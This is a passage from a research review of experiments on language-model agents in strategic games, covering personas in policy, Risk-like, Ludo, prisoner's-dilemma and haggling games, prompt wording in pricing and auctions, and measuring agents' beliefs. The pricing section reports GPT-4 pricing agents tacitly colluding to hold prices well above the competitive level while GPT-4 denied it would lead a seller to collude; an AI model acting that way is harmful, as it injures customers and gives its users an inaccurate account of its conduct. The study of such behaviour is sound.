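| Tragedy, Qwen-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Tragedy, Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
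| Tragedy, Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tragedy, Llama-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The most striking result is that Qwen-32B, when shown the payoffs in the Tragedy scenarios, reached an equilibrium in 90% of games without personas and in none with them. Removing the personas had no effect when the payoffs were hidden, and showing the payoffs had no effect when the personas remained. Qwen-7B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B never reached an equilibrium in these scenarios under any condition, so their personas can't have been the only obstacle.

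A role can lead an agent away from the choice its payoffs favour. In one example, a Qwen-7B agent playing an industrialist, with a persona and hidden payoffs, faced an economic crisis in which the government had suspended regulation. The agent acknowledged that the situation favoured polluting, but chose clean production because an industrialist must balance profit against "long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility". Its persona mentioned neither sustainability nor responsibility. The model seems to have added them based on what industrialists say in public, or on its own default preference for responsible choices.

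The design has a serious confound, though, because the prompt without a persona also included the instruction "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided." Either removing the persona or adding this instruction could have produced the 90%. Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tested seven persona wordings, including one that could separate the two effects, in which agents kept their personas but were ordered to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style. However, they report only the number of distinct outcomes across the seven wordings, which averaged between 2.2 and 2.4 per scenario and reached five in some. We can't tell from this count whether the order to maximise restored the equilibrium, or whether another wording, which made the industrialist a profit-maximising executive who sees regulation as a threat, led to more pollution.

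The measure is also strict, because an equilibrium usually fails if even one agent deviates. If each of the four agents followed its payoffs 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would do so in about 66% of games (0.9⁴). At 50% each, all four would do so in about 6% of games. Some agents may therefore have followed the payoff table even when the equilibrium rate is zero. In another of the examples, a Qwen-7B industrialist with a persona saw the table and chose to pollute because the payoff was 14 or 15. If the activist in such a game campaigns regardless of the payoffs, the group misses the equilibrium.

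The outcomes of the Tragedy scenarios support this reading. When the payoffs were hidden, personas raised the share of games with fully green outcomes from 27% to 45% for Llama-8B and from 22% to 58% for Mistral-7B. When the payoffs were shown, groups with personas reached neither the equilibrium nor the Green Transition, so the four agents cannot all have made the same choice. These results also make it less striking that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green, because agents with personas reached equilibrium almost only in scenarios where the Green Transition was an equilibrium.

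The Green scenarios raise a further doubt, because Qwen-32B fell to 16.6% in them when it had the payoff table and no persona. An agent that follows its payoffs should do well in both kinds of game. Qwen-32B may have favoured whichever option looked selfish, which was correct in 12 scenarios and wrong in 41, or it may have struggled to read a table with 16 outcomes. Either way, removing the persona did not make it a reliable payoff maximiser. The counts of which equilibrium the agents reached don't settle the matter, because one tally lists 93 Tragedies for the two Qwen models and another lists none.

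Mistral-7B and Llama-8B also used terms such as "Nash" and "best response" freely in their explanations, but they missed every equilibrium in the Tragedy scenarios. Judging them by their explanations would therefore overstate their strategic ability.

### Turning a persona into numbers

In the policy game, the model had to choose a move directly from the character it was given. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, split this into stages. They built PERIL, a world-conquest game inspired by the board game Risk, in which players place armies, attack neighbouring regions and move troops until one player holds the whole map. The language model set priorities before the game, and a simple program then chose every move according to them.

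Each priority is a number from 0 to 100, with a default of 5, assigned to a rule of thumb such as attacking when you have at least twice as many units as the defender. On every turn the program lists the legal moves, scores them using the priorities and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its score. If one move scores 30 and the only alternative scores 10, the program has a three in four chance of picking the first.

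Licato and colleagues compared two ways of getting these numbers from a persona. In the direct method, the model read the persona, the rules of the game and the list of rules of thumb, then wrote a number for each rule of thumb. In the other method, it answered a personality questionnaire in character without seeing the rules of thumb. One statement was "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." The four answers ranged from very false, worth −2 points, to very true, worth +2. Answering "very true" to this statement added 2 points to the priority for placing armies next to the player with the fewest regions and subtracted 2 from the priority for placing them next to the player with the most.

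The program then divides each rule's total by the highest total it could have received. Call the result r. When r is positive, the priority is

w = 5 + 47.5r

so a rule with half the possible points gets a priority of 28.75, and a rule with all of them gets 52.5. A rule with no points stays at the default of 5. Both methods end in the same kind of numbers, and the same program plays the game, so the comparison isolates the questionnaire quite well.

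The players were 50 short personas, chosen from 175,000 to differ as much as possible on five features that GPT-4o-mini had rated, including strategic thinking and willingness to take risks. They played 1,225 two-player games per run, and the researchers estimated each player's skill with a rating system similar to that of chess. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire, a persona's rating for strategic thinking correlated with its skill at 0.49 in one run and 0.40 in the other. With the direct method, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.05. Mistral Small and Llama 4 showed broadly the same contrast, while Llama 3 was less consistent. For most models, the rating for risk-taking had little relation to skill under either method.

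In GPT-4's first questionnaire run, the geopolitical strategist persona ranked first and the young child laughing at a street performer ranked last. Less predictably, the person with a fear of throwing things away ranked fifth.

These models evidently could describe how a strategist thinks, but when asked for the priorities directly, they failed to turn that description into suitable numbers. The questionnaire provided this conversion through a fixed table that linked each answer to rules of the game. Licato and colleagues had edited the questionnaire by hand after GPT-4 drafted it, so some of the strategic sense in the result came from the researchers.

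They conclude that a persona alone may change an agent's style without substantially changing its decisions. However, their data suggest that the direct method did produce players of consistently different strength, since player rankings from its two runs had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the two questionnaire runs. The ratings of the personas couldn't predict which of these players would be strong. Strategists outplayed children when a questionnaire came between persona and game, but the tournament had no players without a persona, so it doesn't show whether adding a strategist persona improves on having none.

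### Personas against habits in Ludo

In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) had six models choose moves directly in Ludo, a game in which players roll a die and race four pieces around a board. Landing on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to the start, but pieces on certain safe squares can't be captured. Jain and Kumar built 480 positions, 40 for each of 12 types of choice, and asked each model which piece it would move, both without a persona and with each of four personas. The aggressive persona put captures first, the greedy one put getting home first, the safe one preferred safe squares, and the unforgiving one retaliated after a capture.

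The table shows how often each model captured a piece, as a percentage of its legal answers, when the alternative was to move to a safe square.

| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Greedy | Safe | Unforgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66 | 84 | 75 | 88 | 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 71 | 80 | 63 | 39 |
| Qwen-Plus | 42 | 15 | 53 | 40 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 17 |
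| Llama 4 Scout | 29 | 19 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10 | 20 | 23 | 15 | 25 |

Jain and Kumar draw attention to Haiku, whose capture rate rose from 66% to 88% when it was told to play safely. That instruction backfired, but all four personas raised Haiku's capture rate. In Gemma and Scout, all four lowered it, including the aggressive one. For these three models, having a persona seems to have mattered more than the persona's content. A developer who tried only the safe persona on Gemma would have seen the capture rate fall from 34% to 11% and concluded that the persona worked, but telling Gemma to attack also lowered the rate, to 14%. A persona therefore needs to be tested against one with the opposite content, as well as against no persona.

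Small differences in this table mean little because each figure is based on at most 40 positions. Qwen-2.5-7B's figures are based on far fewer, because more than half of its answers to this type of choice were illegal moves when it had no persona.

Jain and Kumar also scored how well each model's behaviour matched each persona. Most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They call the greedy persona the most effective, with a score of 0.83 for Qwen-Plus, and suggest that it works because getting pieces home is a concrete goal, whereas aggression is a vague style. Their results don't support this explanation well, though it is plausible. The aggressive persona was just as concrete, since it told the model to capture opponents' pieces whenever possible. And when Qwen-Plus could either capture a piece or bring one of its own home for good, it chose home 80% of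 the time with no persona and 88% with the greedy one, so most of the behaviour that seemed to come from the persona was there without it.

The aggressive persona had a much larger effect on Qwen-Plus in that same choice, raising its capture rate from 20% to 93%. But when the alternative to capturing was a safe square, the same persona lowered the rate from 42% to 15%.

In other cases, the persona had no effect. When DeepSeek-Chat could either capture a piece or bring one home, it always captured, under every persona, including the greedy one, whose instructions explicitly ranked finishing above capturing. Jain and Kumar described the board as lists of numbers and left each model to work out the legal moves, so a model could fail to follow its persona because it misunderstood the position. DeepSeek-Chat may not have detected that a piece could finish.

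### Split or Steal

A trait like forgiveness only shows after something has gone wrong, so a single move reveals little about it. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had agents with personas play 15 rounds with the same partner. In each round, both players say something and then secretly choose to split or steal. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with splitting as cooperation and stealing as defection.

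Leon and colleagues wrote 20 personas, including Beatriz, who believes the best of people, Pedro, who is charming but always after a profit, and Hugo, who retaliates if someone betrays him. Four small open models played every persona at two temperature settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Their partner was GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt, and the conversations were in European Portuguese. There were 160 sessions and 2,400 rounds in total.

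In about 74% of the rounds, both players split. In fewer than 11%, one player stole while the other split. Behavior differed clearly between models. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most of their sessions, at both temperatures. The two Gemma models varied more. Some of their sessions fitted a rule of copying the partner's last move, and others fitted a rule of never splitting again after a betrayal.

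The personas had some influence. Leon and colleagues sorted them into five groups by personality, and the groups marked by trust and by a sense of duty were the most consistently cooperative. The "analytical" group stole more often from a partner who split, but it had only two members. One was André, who loves risk and prefers a high reward to safety, so his taste for risk could explain the group's behavior, rather than an analytical personality.

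It's hard to say how much of the cooperation came from the personas, since every agent apparently had one. Models with no persona also tend to cooperate, as the previous section described, so 74% may be close to what these models would have done by default.

The experiment also rarely showed how the agents respond to betrayal, because the rarest outcome was GPT-4.1 mini stealing from an agent that split. If the partner never steals, Hugo has nothing to avenge and splits every round, as Beatriz does. An agent that copies its partner's last move also looks the same as one that always splits. The personas may have given the agents strategies that differ in how they respond to betrayal, but this partner rarely triggered those responses. Testing for them would require a scripted partner that steals in set rounds.

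### Buying and selling

Personas had a much larger effect in a haggling game. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over an item that cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency and was worth at most 60 to the buyer. Neither side knew the other's figure. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller, and a price below 50 as a win for the buyer. The models played 1,737 games with six personas and a control with no persona. The opponent also varied, so each row averages over many pairings.

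| Persona | Seller wins | Average price as seller | Buyer wins | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 55.96 | 63% | 46.38 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.08 | 62% | 47.04 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.57 | 55% | 49.04 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.50 | 61% | 46.74 |
| None | 33% | 47.54 | 48% | 50.99 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.88 | 42% | 52.39 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.63 | 44% | 52.33 |

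The seller and buyer have 20 units of surplus to divide, the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. At the average prices, a competitive seller gains about 16 units and an altruistic one less than 4. These personas changed the terms of the deals as well as the tone of the conversation. Someone who makes a sales agent altruistic to please customers would give away most of the margin.

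The wording helps to explain why. Jeon and colleagues told the competitive buyer in one sample game to "push aggressively" and to spend as little as possible. This persona prompt includes an instruction on how to bargain, so the agent does not have to work out what a competitive person would do about the price. In PERIL, by contrast, a description of a retired intelligence officer contains no instruction about where to put the armies.

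The same feature can also cause problems. In that sample game, the prompt for a desperate seller said "Beg and plead to lower the ZUP you have to spend", but ZUP is the currency, which only buyers spend. If other desperate sellers had the same wording, this may partly explain why their average price was no better than that of sellers with no persona, while desperate buyers paid about 4 units less than buyers without one.

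Results differed even more between models than between personas. As sellers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 68% of its games and GPT-4o 64%, compared with 8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The persona results pool all six models, so they don't show whether a competitive persona helps weak bargainers or mainly helps models that already bargain well. All of these models are now old, and newer ones could respond differently.

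### What seems to make a persona matter

These games suggest several conditions under which a persona changes strategy, but the experiments tested only some of them directly.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad compared agents that were shown the payoffs with agents that were not. In the Qwen models, agents with and without personas differed little when the payoffs were hidden and a lot when they were shown. This is probably because showing the payoffs drew the agents without personas away from the story, not because it strengthened the personas. When the payoffs were hidden, both kinds of agent had only the story to go on, and they followed it. The payoff table, with an instruction to follow it, gave the agents without personas an alternative, while the agents with personas mostly stuck to their roles. Results from the other two models show that this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

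Licato and colleagues also tested translation into decision rules directly in PERIL, keeping the personas and the game the same and varying only how the priorities were produced. The test used a single game, and the models could not change their priorities once play began. Still, the result fits the haggling experiment, where at least some of the persona texts already included tactics. For Dana's bicycle agent, this suggests that "patient" is a weaker choice than a rule such as refusing any offer below $170 until the third day.

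None of these persona studies tested a concrete goal by itself. The Ludo personas differed in both their goals and how concretely those goals were stated. Huynh and colleagues isolated a stated goal in their climate experiment, but their agents had no personas. The most informative test would put a persona and an explicit order to maximise the payoff in the same prompt. Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran this version but didn't report it in detail.

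The model's default appears to matter in almost every game. Llama-8B's equilibrium rates barely changed in the policy game, Phi-4 nearly always split, and DeepSeek-Chat chose a capture over bringing a piece home under every persona. The selection account predicts this for a model whose post-training has made one character very likely. But no one varied the default experimentally. The models also differ in size, training data and ability to follow the rules, and any of these could explain why personas have little effect on some of them.

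### How closely assigned personalities match people

A persona can change an agent's moves without making it play like a person who fits the description. None of these five experiments had people with the relevant personalities play the same game. Licato and colleagues claim at most face validity for their results, meaning that the behaviour looks right to an observer, and say that anything more would require a proper study of people.

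Even plausibility may be too easy a test of a persona's behavior when models are the judges. In PERIL, GPT-4o-mini judged which personas were strategic thinkers, and GPT-4 then answered the questionnaire as those personas. Both models learned from human writing, which portrays strategists, but not small children, as planners. They can agree because they share this stereotype, whether or not real strategists would play the game that way.

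The agents' behavior in Split or Steal can be roughly compared with research on people. Leon and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by John Kagel and Peter McGee that agreeable people cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and agents with trusting, agreeable personas also cooperated more. A 2011 study by Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues linked high openness to experience with cooperation, but the analytical personas, which Leon and colleagues grouped together for their high openness, were more likely to exploit their partner. This mismatch is only weak evidence of a difference between agents and people, because the group had two personas and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the personality profiles from short descriptions.

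Lönnqvist and colleagues also found that personality predicted people's choices when they played for real money but made no detectable difference when the game was hypothetical. This makes it hard to know which human results an agent should match. Its payoffs are numbers in a prompt, so its situation is closer to the hypothetical game. An agent that acts out its assigned personality in such a game may be more consistent with its description than a person would be.

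Horton and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by fitting mixtures of personas to people's choices in the sharing games. The success of these mixtures is a reason to check personas against human data, but not a reason to assume that a model given a description written from scratch will behave like the people described.

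## Experiments that change only the wording of an instruction

Some of the persona prompts in the previous section, such as the competitive haggler's, also included instructions on how to act, so their results combine the effects of the character and the tactic. Researchers can isolate the effect of instructions by giving the agent no character and changing a sentence or two of its task. In the climate game, one opening that stated the agent's goal stopped nearly all the pointless contributions by two of the models. The experiments below mostly keep the goal fixed and change other parts of the prompt, such as mentions of risk, rivals or the benefits of a lower price.

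### Two prompts for the same pricing job

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents in a simulated market with two firms. Each agent set one firm's price in each of 300 periods. After each period, it saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not send each other messages, and the prompt did not mention that the rival was also a computer program.

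Each unit costs 1 to make. Most customers prefer the cheaper seller, but the products differ slightly, so a small price cut doesn't win everyone. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

qᵢ = 100 · e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)))

units, where the 1 in the denominator accounts for customers who buy from neither firm. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn about 22.3 each. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 for each product and earn 33.75 from each.

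The monopoly price is hard to sustain. If one firm stays at 1.92, the other can cut its price to 1.65, sell 63 units instead of 37 and earn a profit of about 41, while the first firm's profit falls to about 20. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, high prices can last only if each seller expects to lose more later from cutting its price than it gains now.

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt. In both, they told the agent to treat maximising the user's long-run profit as its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The versions differed in the rest of the opening paragraph.

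| | Profit wording | Undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Keep the goal of maximising profit in mind | Include "possibly risky or aggressive options" to gather data |
| Reminder | "you should not take actions which undermine profitability" | "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" |
| When to settle on a strategy | No advice | Only when confident that it yields the most profit |

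They ran each version 21 times with GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. Of the five models they had tried, only GPT-4 reliably found the best price when it had a market to itself. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. The undercutting wording led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The profit wording led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

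Neither wording suggests cooperating with the other seller. The undercutting wording says that a lower price than the competitor's will typically sell more, but the agents already knew this. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit wording whether it was true, the agents said yes in all 20 samples. The reminder therefore probably worked by drawing attention to undercutting. But the two wordings also give different advice on risk and on when to settle, so we can't tell how much each phrase contributed.

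A smaller experiment by the same team changed only one reminder in the prompt. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly in a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The item was worth the same to both, so in the standard equilibrium each bids the full value and earns nothing. Each prompt included one true reminder, either that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits for the winner, or that higher bids are more likely to win. Over twelve runs with each reminder, the agents' average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with the first and 0.6% with the second.

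### Fear of a price war

A seller may keep its price high because it expects its rival to respond to any price cut with one of its own. Prices alone can't reveal this belief, because the rival has nothing to retaliate against if the seller never cuts. Economists describe such retaliation as off the path of play, meaning that it would happen only if someone acted differently.

Fish and colleagues looked for the belief in the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given the profit wording.

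The researchers also tested whether a written worry affects the price. They rewound the runs to early periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence that warned against a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. This procedure also erased the agent's other notes, which could have changed the price by itself. However, prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers erased the same notes and inserted a sentence about undercutting, so the content of the sentences must have mattered.

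The warning raised prices by 0.058 for agents with the undercutting wording but only by 0.020 for agents with the profit wording. This suggests that the profit wording had already made agents avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention price wars. Both increases are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92. A worry that lasts 300 periods might have a larger effect than one inserted sentence, but fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

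The agents did retaliate, but only mildly. When a rival's previous price was 0.10 lower, an agent's price was on average about 0.01 lower with the profit wording and about 0.002 lower with the undercutting wording. At the profit-wording rate, an agent whose rival cut its price from 1.92 to 1.65 would lower its own by less than 0.03 in the next period. The agents may therefore have overestimated how strongly their rivals would retaliate, although an average over mostly small price changes might not predict the response to a large one. Fish and colleagues leave open what in the model's training makes it wary of price wars.

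The profit wording did well against a copy of itself but less well against an agent with the undercutting wording. Both agents still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more.

### Newer models and a shorter horizon

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its exact prices are mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from December 2025, set to a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, again well above the competitive price of 1.47. In 2025, the same team had also found high prices, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. The GPT-5.2 test used only the profit wording, so it doesn't show whether the choice of wording still matters.

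Instructions can also fail to have the effect theory predicts. A seller who cares less about the future has less to fear from retaliation and so more reason to cut prices. In 2025, Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting wording that profit is always preferable sooner than later. Over twelve runs, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that even playing down the future made the model think about it more.

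*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tells agents to maximise profit over different time horizons. It argues that a difference in patience between sellers undermines collusion, because the impatient one has more to gain from cutting its price. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since Fish and colleagues gave both sellers the same preference for early profit.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most of the evidence on pricing algorithms comes from markets with two sellers. Theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers, so the same wording might raise prices less in a larger market.

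### Why risk attitude doesn't matter in a second-price auction

Neither pricing prompt is clearly a mistake, because the best price depends on what the rival will do. Second-price auctions avoid this problem because bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others bid. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

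Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $8. A bid of $10 wins the item for $8, a gain of $2, while a bid of $7 loses the auction and gains nothing. If the highest rival bid is $11, a bid of $10 loses and costs nothing, while a bid of $13 wins the item for $11, a loss of $1.

If the item is worth v and the highest rival bid is h, winning yields v − h, which is positive only when h is below v. A bid of v wins in exactly those cases. Bidding lower can change the result only by losing a profitable auction, and bidding higher only by winning an auction at a loss.

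A bidder's attitude to risk makes no difference. Underbidding doesn't let a cautious bidder trade a lower average payoff for less uncertainty, because whatever the rivals bid, neither underbidding nor overbidding pays more than a truthful bid. This holds for any bidder who prefers more money to less and knows what the item is worth.

Bidding below value does make sense in a first-price auction, where a truthful bid leaves the winner with no profit. But even there, a cautious bidder should bid higher than a risk-neutral one, because a lower bid improves the price but raises the chance of losing the auction and gaining nothing.

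### Risk instructions in auctions and school matching

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions with three bidders, each given a random value for the item from $0 to $49. They chose four older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, because these still made enough errors to study.

Without a risk instruction, the average bid was $2.67 below the item's value. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, as one would in a first-price auction. In a wider set of tests, GPT-4o said it would bid below value in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions and 68% of those for second-price auctions. It seems to have applied the same familiar rule of thumb to both.

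Zhu and colleagues then described each bidder's attitude to risk by telling it what it would pay for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. The risk-averse bidder would pay only $4, the risk-neutral one $5, and the risk-seeking one $6. The researchers call these descriptions personas, though each specifies a certainty equivalent rather than a role or a life story. The $4 corresponds to a risk aversion g of about 0.24, which is lower than that of the average person in three of the four cities in the survey described earlier.

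Even this mild aversion to risk lowered the average bid from $2.67 to $4.71 below value. The average absolute error was also $4.71, so practically every bid must have been at or below value. The share of plans that used the language of risk rose from 29% to 99%. All four models did worse, although the effect on bids was not statistically significant in a stricter test that treated each model as a single observation. The risk-neutral instruction helped slightly, reducing the average underbid to $1.82.

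The risk-seeking instruction made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 above value on average, but the average error across all four models rose only from $3.20 to $3.49. If each model made the same number of bids, the other three must have had an average error of at most $1.85, well below their error without the instruction. Those three models had been bidding too low, and the instruction probably corrected part of that error.

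The money a bidder loses isn't proportional to the size of the error. For an item worth $30, with two rivals who bid truthfully, a truthful bidder gains about $3.75 on average. Underbidding by $4.71 costs only about $0.25, because few rival bids fall between the bid and the item's value. Overbidding by $8.40 costs about $1.05, more than a quarter of the expected gain.

Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools. Students apply to the first school on their lists, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choices, where they may displace others. The process ends when no school rejects anyone.

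Ranking schools truthfully is a dominant strategy here too, because a rejection doesn't harm a student's chances at the next school. A student who lists a safer school first could lose a place at the preferred one and gains no protection. The prompt gave the agents their correct order of preference for the four schools, so they only had to copy it.

Zhu and colleagues measured error as the share of the six possible pairs of schools that an agent put in the wrong order. Error rose from 4.2% without a risk instruction to about 18.8% with the risk-averse instruction, or from about one wrong pair in every four rankings to slightly more than one per ranking.

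The agents may have been putting safer schools first, since the prompt also told them which schools were popular and their priority at each. That tactic can work under the procedure Boston's public schools once used, in which other schools might fill up while a student waits for an answer from the first. But Zhu and colleagues did not analyse the explanations in the school experiment, so this is a guess. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking instructions also increased errors, though by less. Since opposite attitudes to risk both increased errors, part of the problem may have been mentioning risk at all in a task where it is irrelevant.

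### Instructions that imply a strategy

An instruction can mislead an agent without mentioning risk. In another version of the auction, Zhu and colleagues asked agents what they expected the other bidders to do and whether this affected what they themselves should do. In this auction the best bid is the same whatever the rivals do, but the question suggests that their behaviour matters. The average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93, and all four models moved further from the truthful bid.

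Other additions helped. Telling agents that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. In the school procedure, telling agents that a rejection only redirects an application cut errors from 4.2% to 0.2%. Both statements gave the agents the specific fact that makes honesty safe. None of the 600 bidding plans written after the first statement repeated its point, even though the bids improved, so judging the instruction by the agents' explanations would have wrongly suggested that it failed.

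Newer models make far fewer mistakes in this auction, but the wording can still cause errors. With the ordinary rules, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of $0.03. Zhu and colleagues then described the same payment rule as a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to an average error of $8.70, largely because it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that format. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Zhu and colleagues report no results for risk instructions on these newer models, so the large effects above may not apply to them.

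### When the default is already cautious

Caution can be a good reason to act differently when a choice involves a real trade-off. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) made the agent the seller in a second-price auction. In each of 60 rounds, the agent set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it would sell. If the highest bid was below the reserve, it earned nothing. Otherwise, it received the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever was higher. A higher reserve can raise the price but makes a sale less likely.

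The study used 40 agents for each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent had the age, gender and field of study of a real participant in an earlier experiment. These profiles stayed the same when the risk instructions changed. Without a risk instruction, the average reserve was 16 for GPT-4o, 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 27 for people.

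Telling the agents to be risk-averse barely changed their reserve prices, while telling them to be risk-seeking raised the prices. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models were already cautious by default, so the instruction to be risk-averse had little effect.

By default, GPT-4o set an average reserve of only about 2 in rounds with a single bidder. In the less favourable of the study's two markets, the chance that a bidder would pay at least r was 1 − (r/100)^(1/3). A seller with a reserve of 2 would sell 73% of the time and earn about 1.5 on average, while one with a reserve of 42 would sell only 25% of the time but earn about 10.5. A seller would need a risk aversion g of about 0.65 to prefer a reserve of 2 to one of 42, and of almost 0.9 for 2 to be the best reserve. GPT-4o may have been that cautious, or it may have failed to work out the better price. A reserve that is too low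 matters less with more bidders, because competition raises the price, and overall the agents earned about as much per round as people did.

The same models responded to both instructions in a second task, where a newspaper seller decides how many copies to order before knowing demand. By default, they ordered close to the amount that maximises expected profit. Risk-averse instructions led to smaller orders and risk-seeking instructions to larger ones, as one would expect from people with those attitudes. Testing only the risk-averse instruction on reserve prices might have suggested that these models ignore instructions about risk.

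### Telling a preference from a mistake

A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that an agent understood a risk instruction. One check is whether any attitude to risk could make the new choice the best one. A newspaper seller who dislikes losses has a good reason to order fewer copies, because unsold copies cost money, so the instruction gives the agent information it needs about its principal. In the second-price auction and in deferred acceptance, no attitude to risk can justify the change, so the instruction caused a mistake.

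The pricing prompts need a different check because they didn't state a preference. Both asked for maximum long-run profit, so a merchant choosing between them would probably not know that the choice affected prices. Asking the model wouldn't have helped much either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

A better experiment would give the same agent the same risk instruction in two tasks, one where risk attitude should matter and one where it shouldn't. An agent that understood the instruction would change its choices only in the first. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues used both kinds of task.

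The same instruction can therefore be good advice in one task and bad advice in another. Suppose Dana tells her agent to be careful with her money. If the agent is auctioning her old bicycle, it might reasonably set a lower reserve price to make a sale more certain. If it is bidding in a second-price auction for a new bicycle worth $200 to her, the same instruction might lead it to bid $180 and lose to someone who bid $190. It would be safer to tell the agent that the bicycle is worth $200 to her and that its bid decides only whether she wins, not what she pays.

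## Experiments on what an agent with a persona takes to be true

In the auctions described above, the prompt gave each bidder the item's value. Outside experiments, an agent usually has to work out such facts from evidence, and if it gets them wrong, a good strategy can still lead to a bad result. Suppose Dana asks her agent to find a used bicycle and gives it the persona of a lifelong fan of steel frames. If the agent overpays for a cracked steel frame, it may have bargained well but misjudged the crack.

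### Three ways to measure a belief

The simplest way to measure an agent's belief is to ask it a question such as "Is the frame cracked?" Asking for a probability gives more detail, since an agent that thinks a crack 55% likely and one that thinks it 95% likely would both answer yes. Researchers can also offer the agent a bet that wins r points if the frame is cracked and loses 1 point if it isn't. If p is the probability of a crack, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), so the bet is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1). That threshold is one third at r = 2 and one fifth at r = 4. An agent that takes the bet at r = 4 but refuses it at r = 2 has revealed that its p is between one fifth and one third, without stating a number.

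Bets help show what people believe because a false boast costs them money. A model has nothing to lose, so its bet can be part of the role. A model playing the steel fan might insist that the frame is sound, then put the chance of a crack at 60% when it has to enter a number on a form. It might also bet as the fan would. If it refuses to bet, that could be because the character dislikes risk.

Without a persona, the three measures agree quite well in strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models had to state probabilities, make decisions and respond to bets, among other tasks. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number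 per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. One stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

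Models' stated beliefs and their decisions don't agree perfectly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contained all the model's information about the patient, adding the diagnosis shouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient had the condition. It improved them in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. The prediction error fell by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

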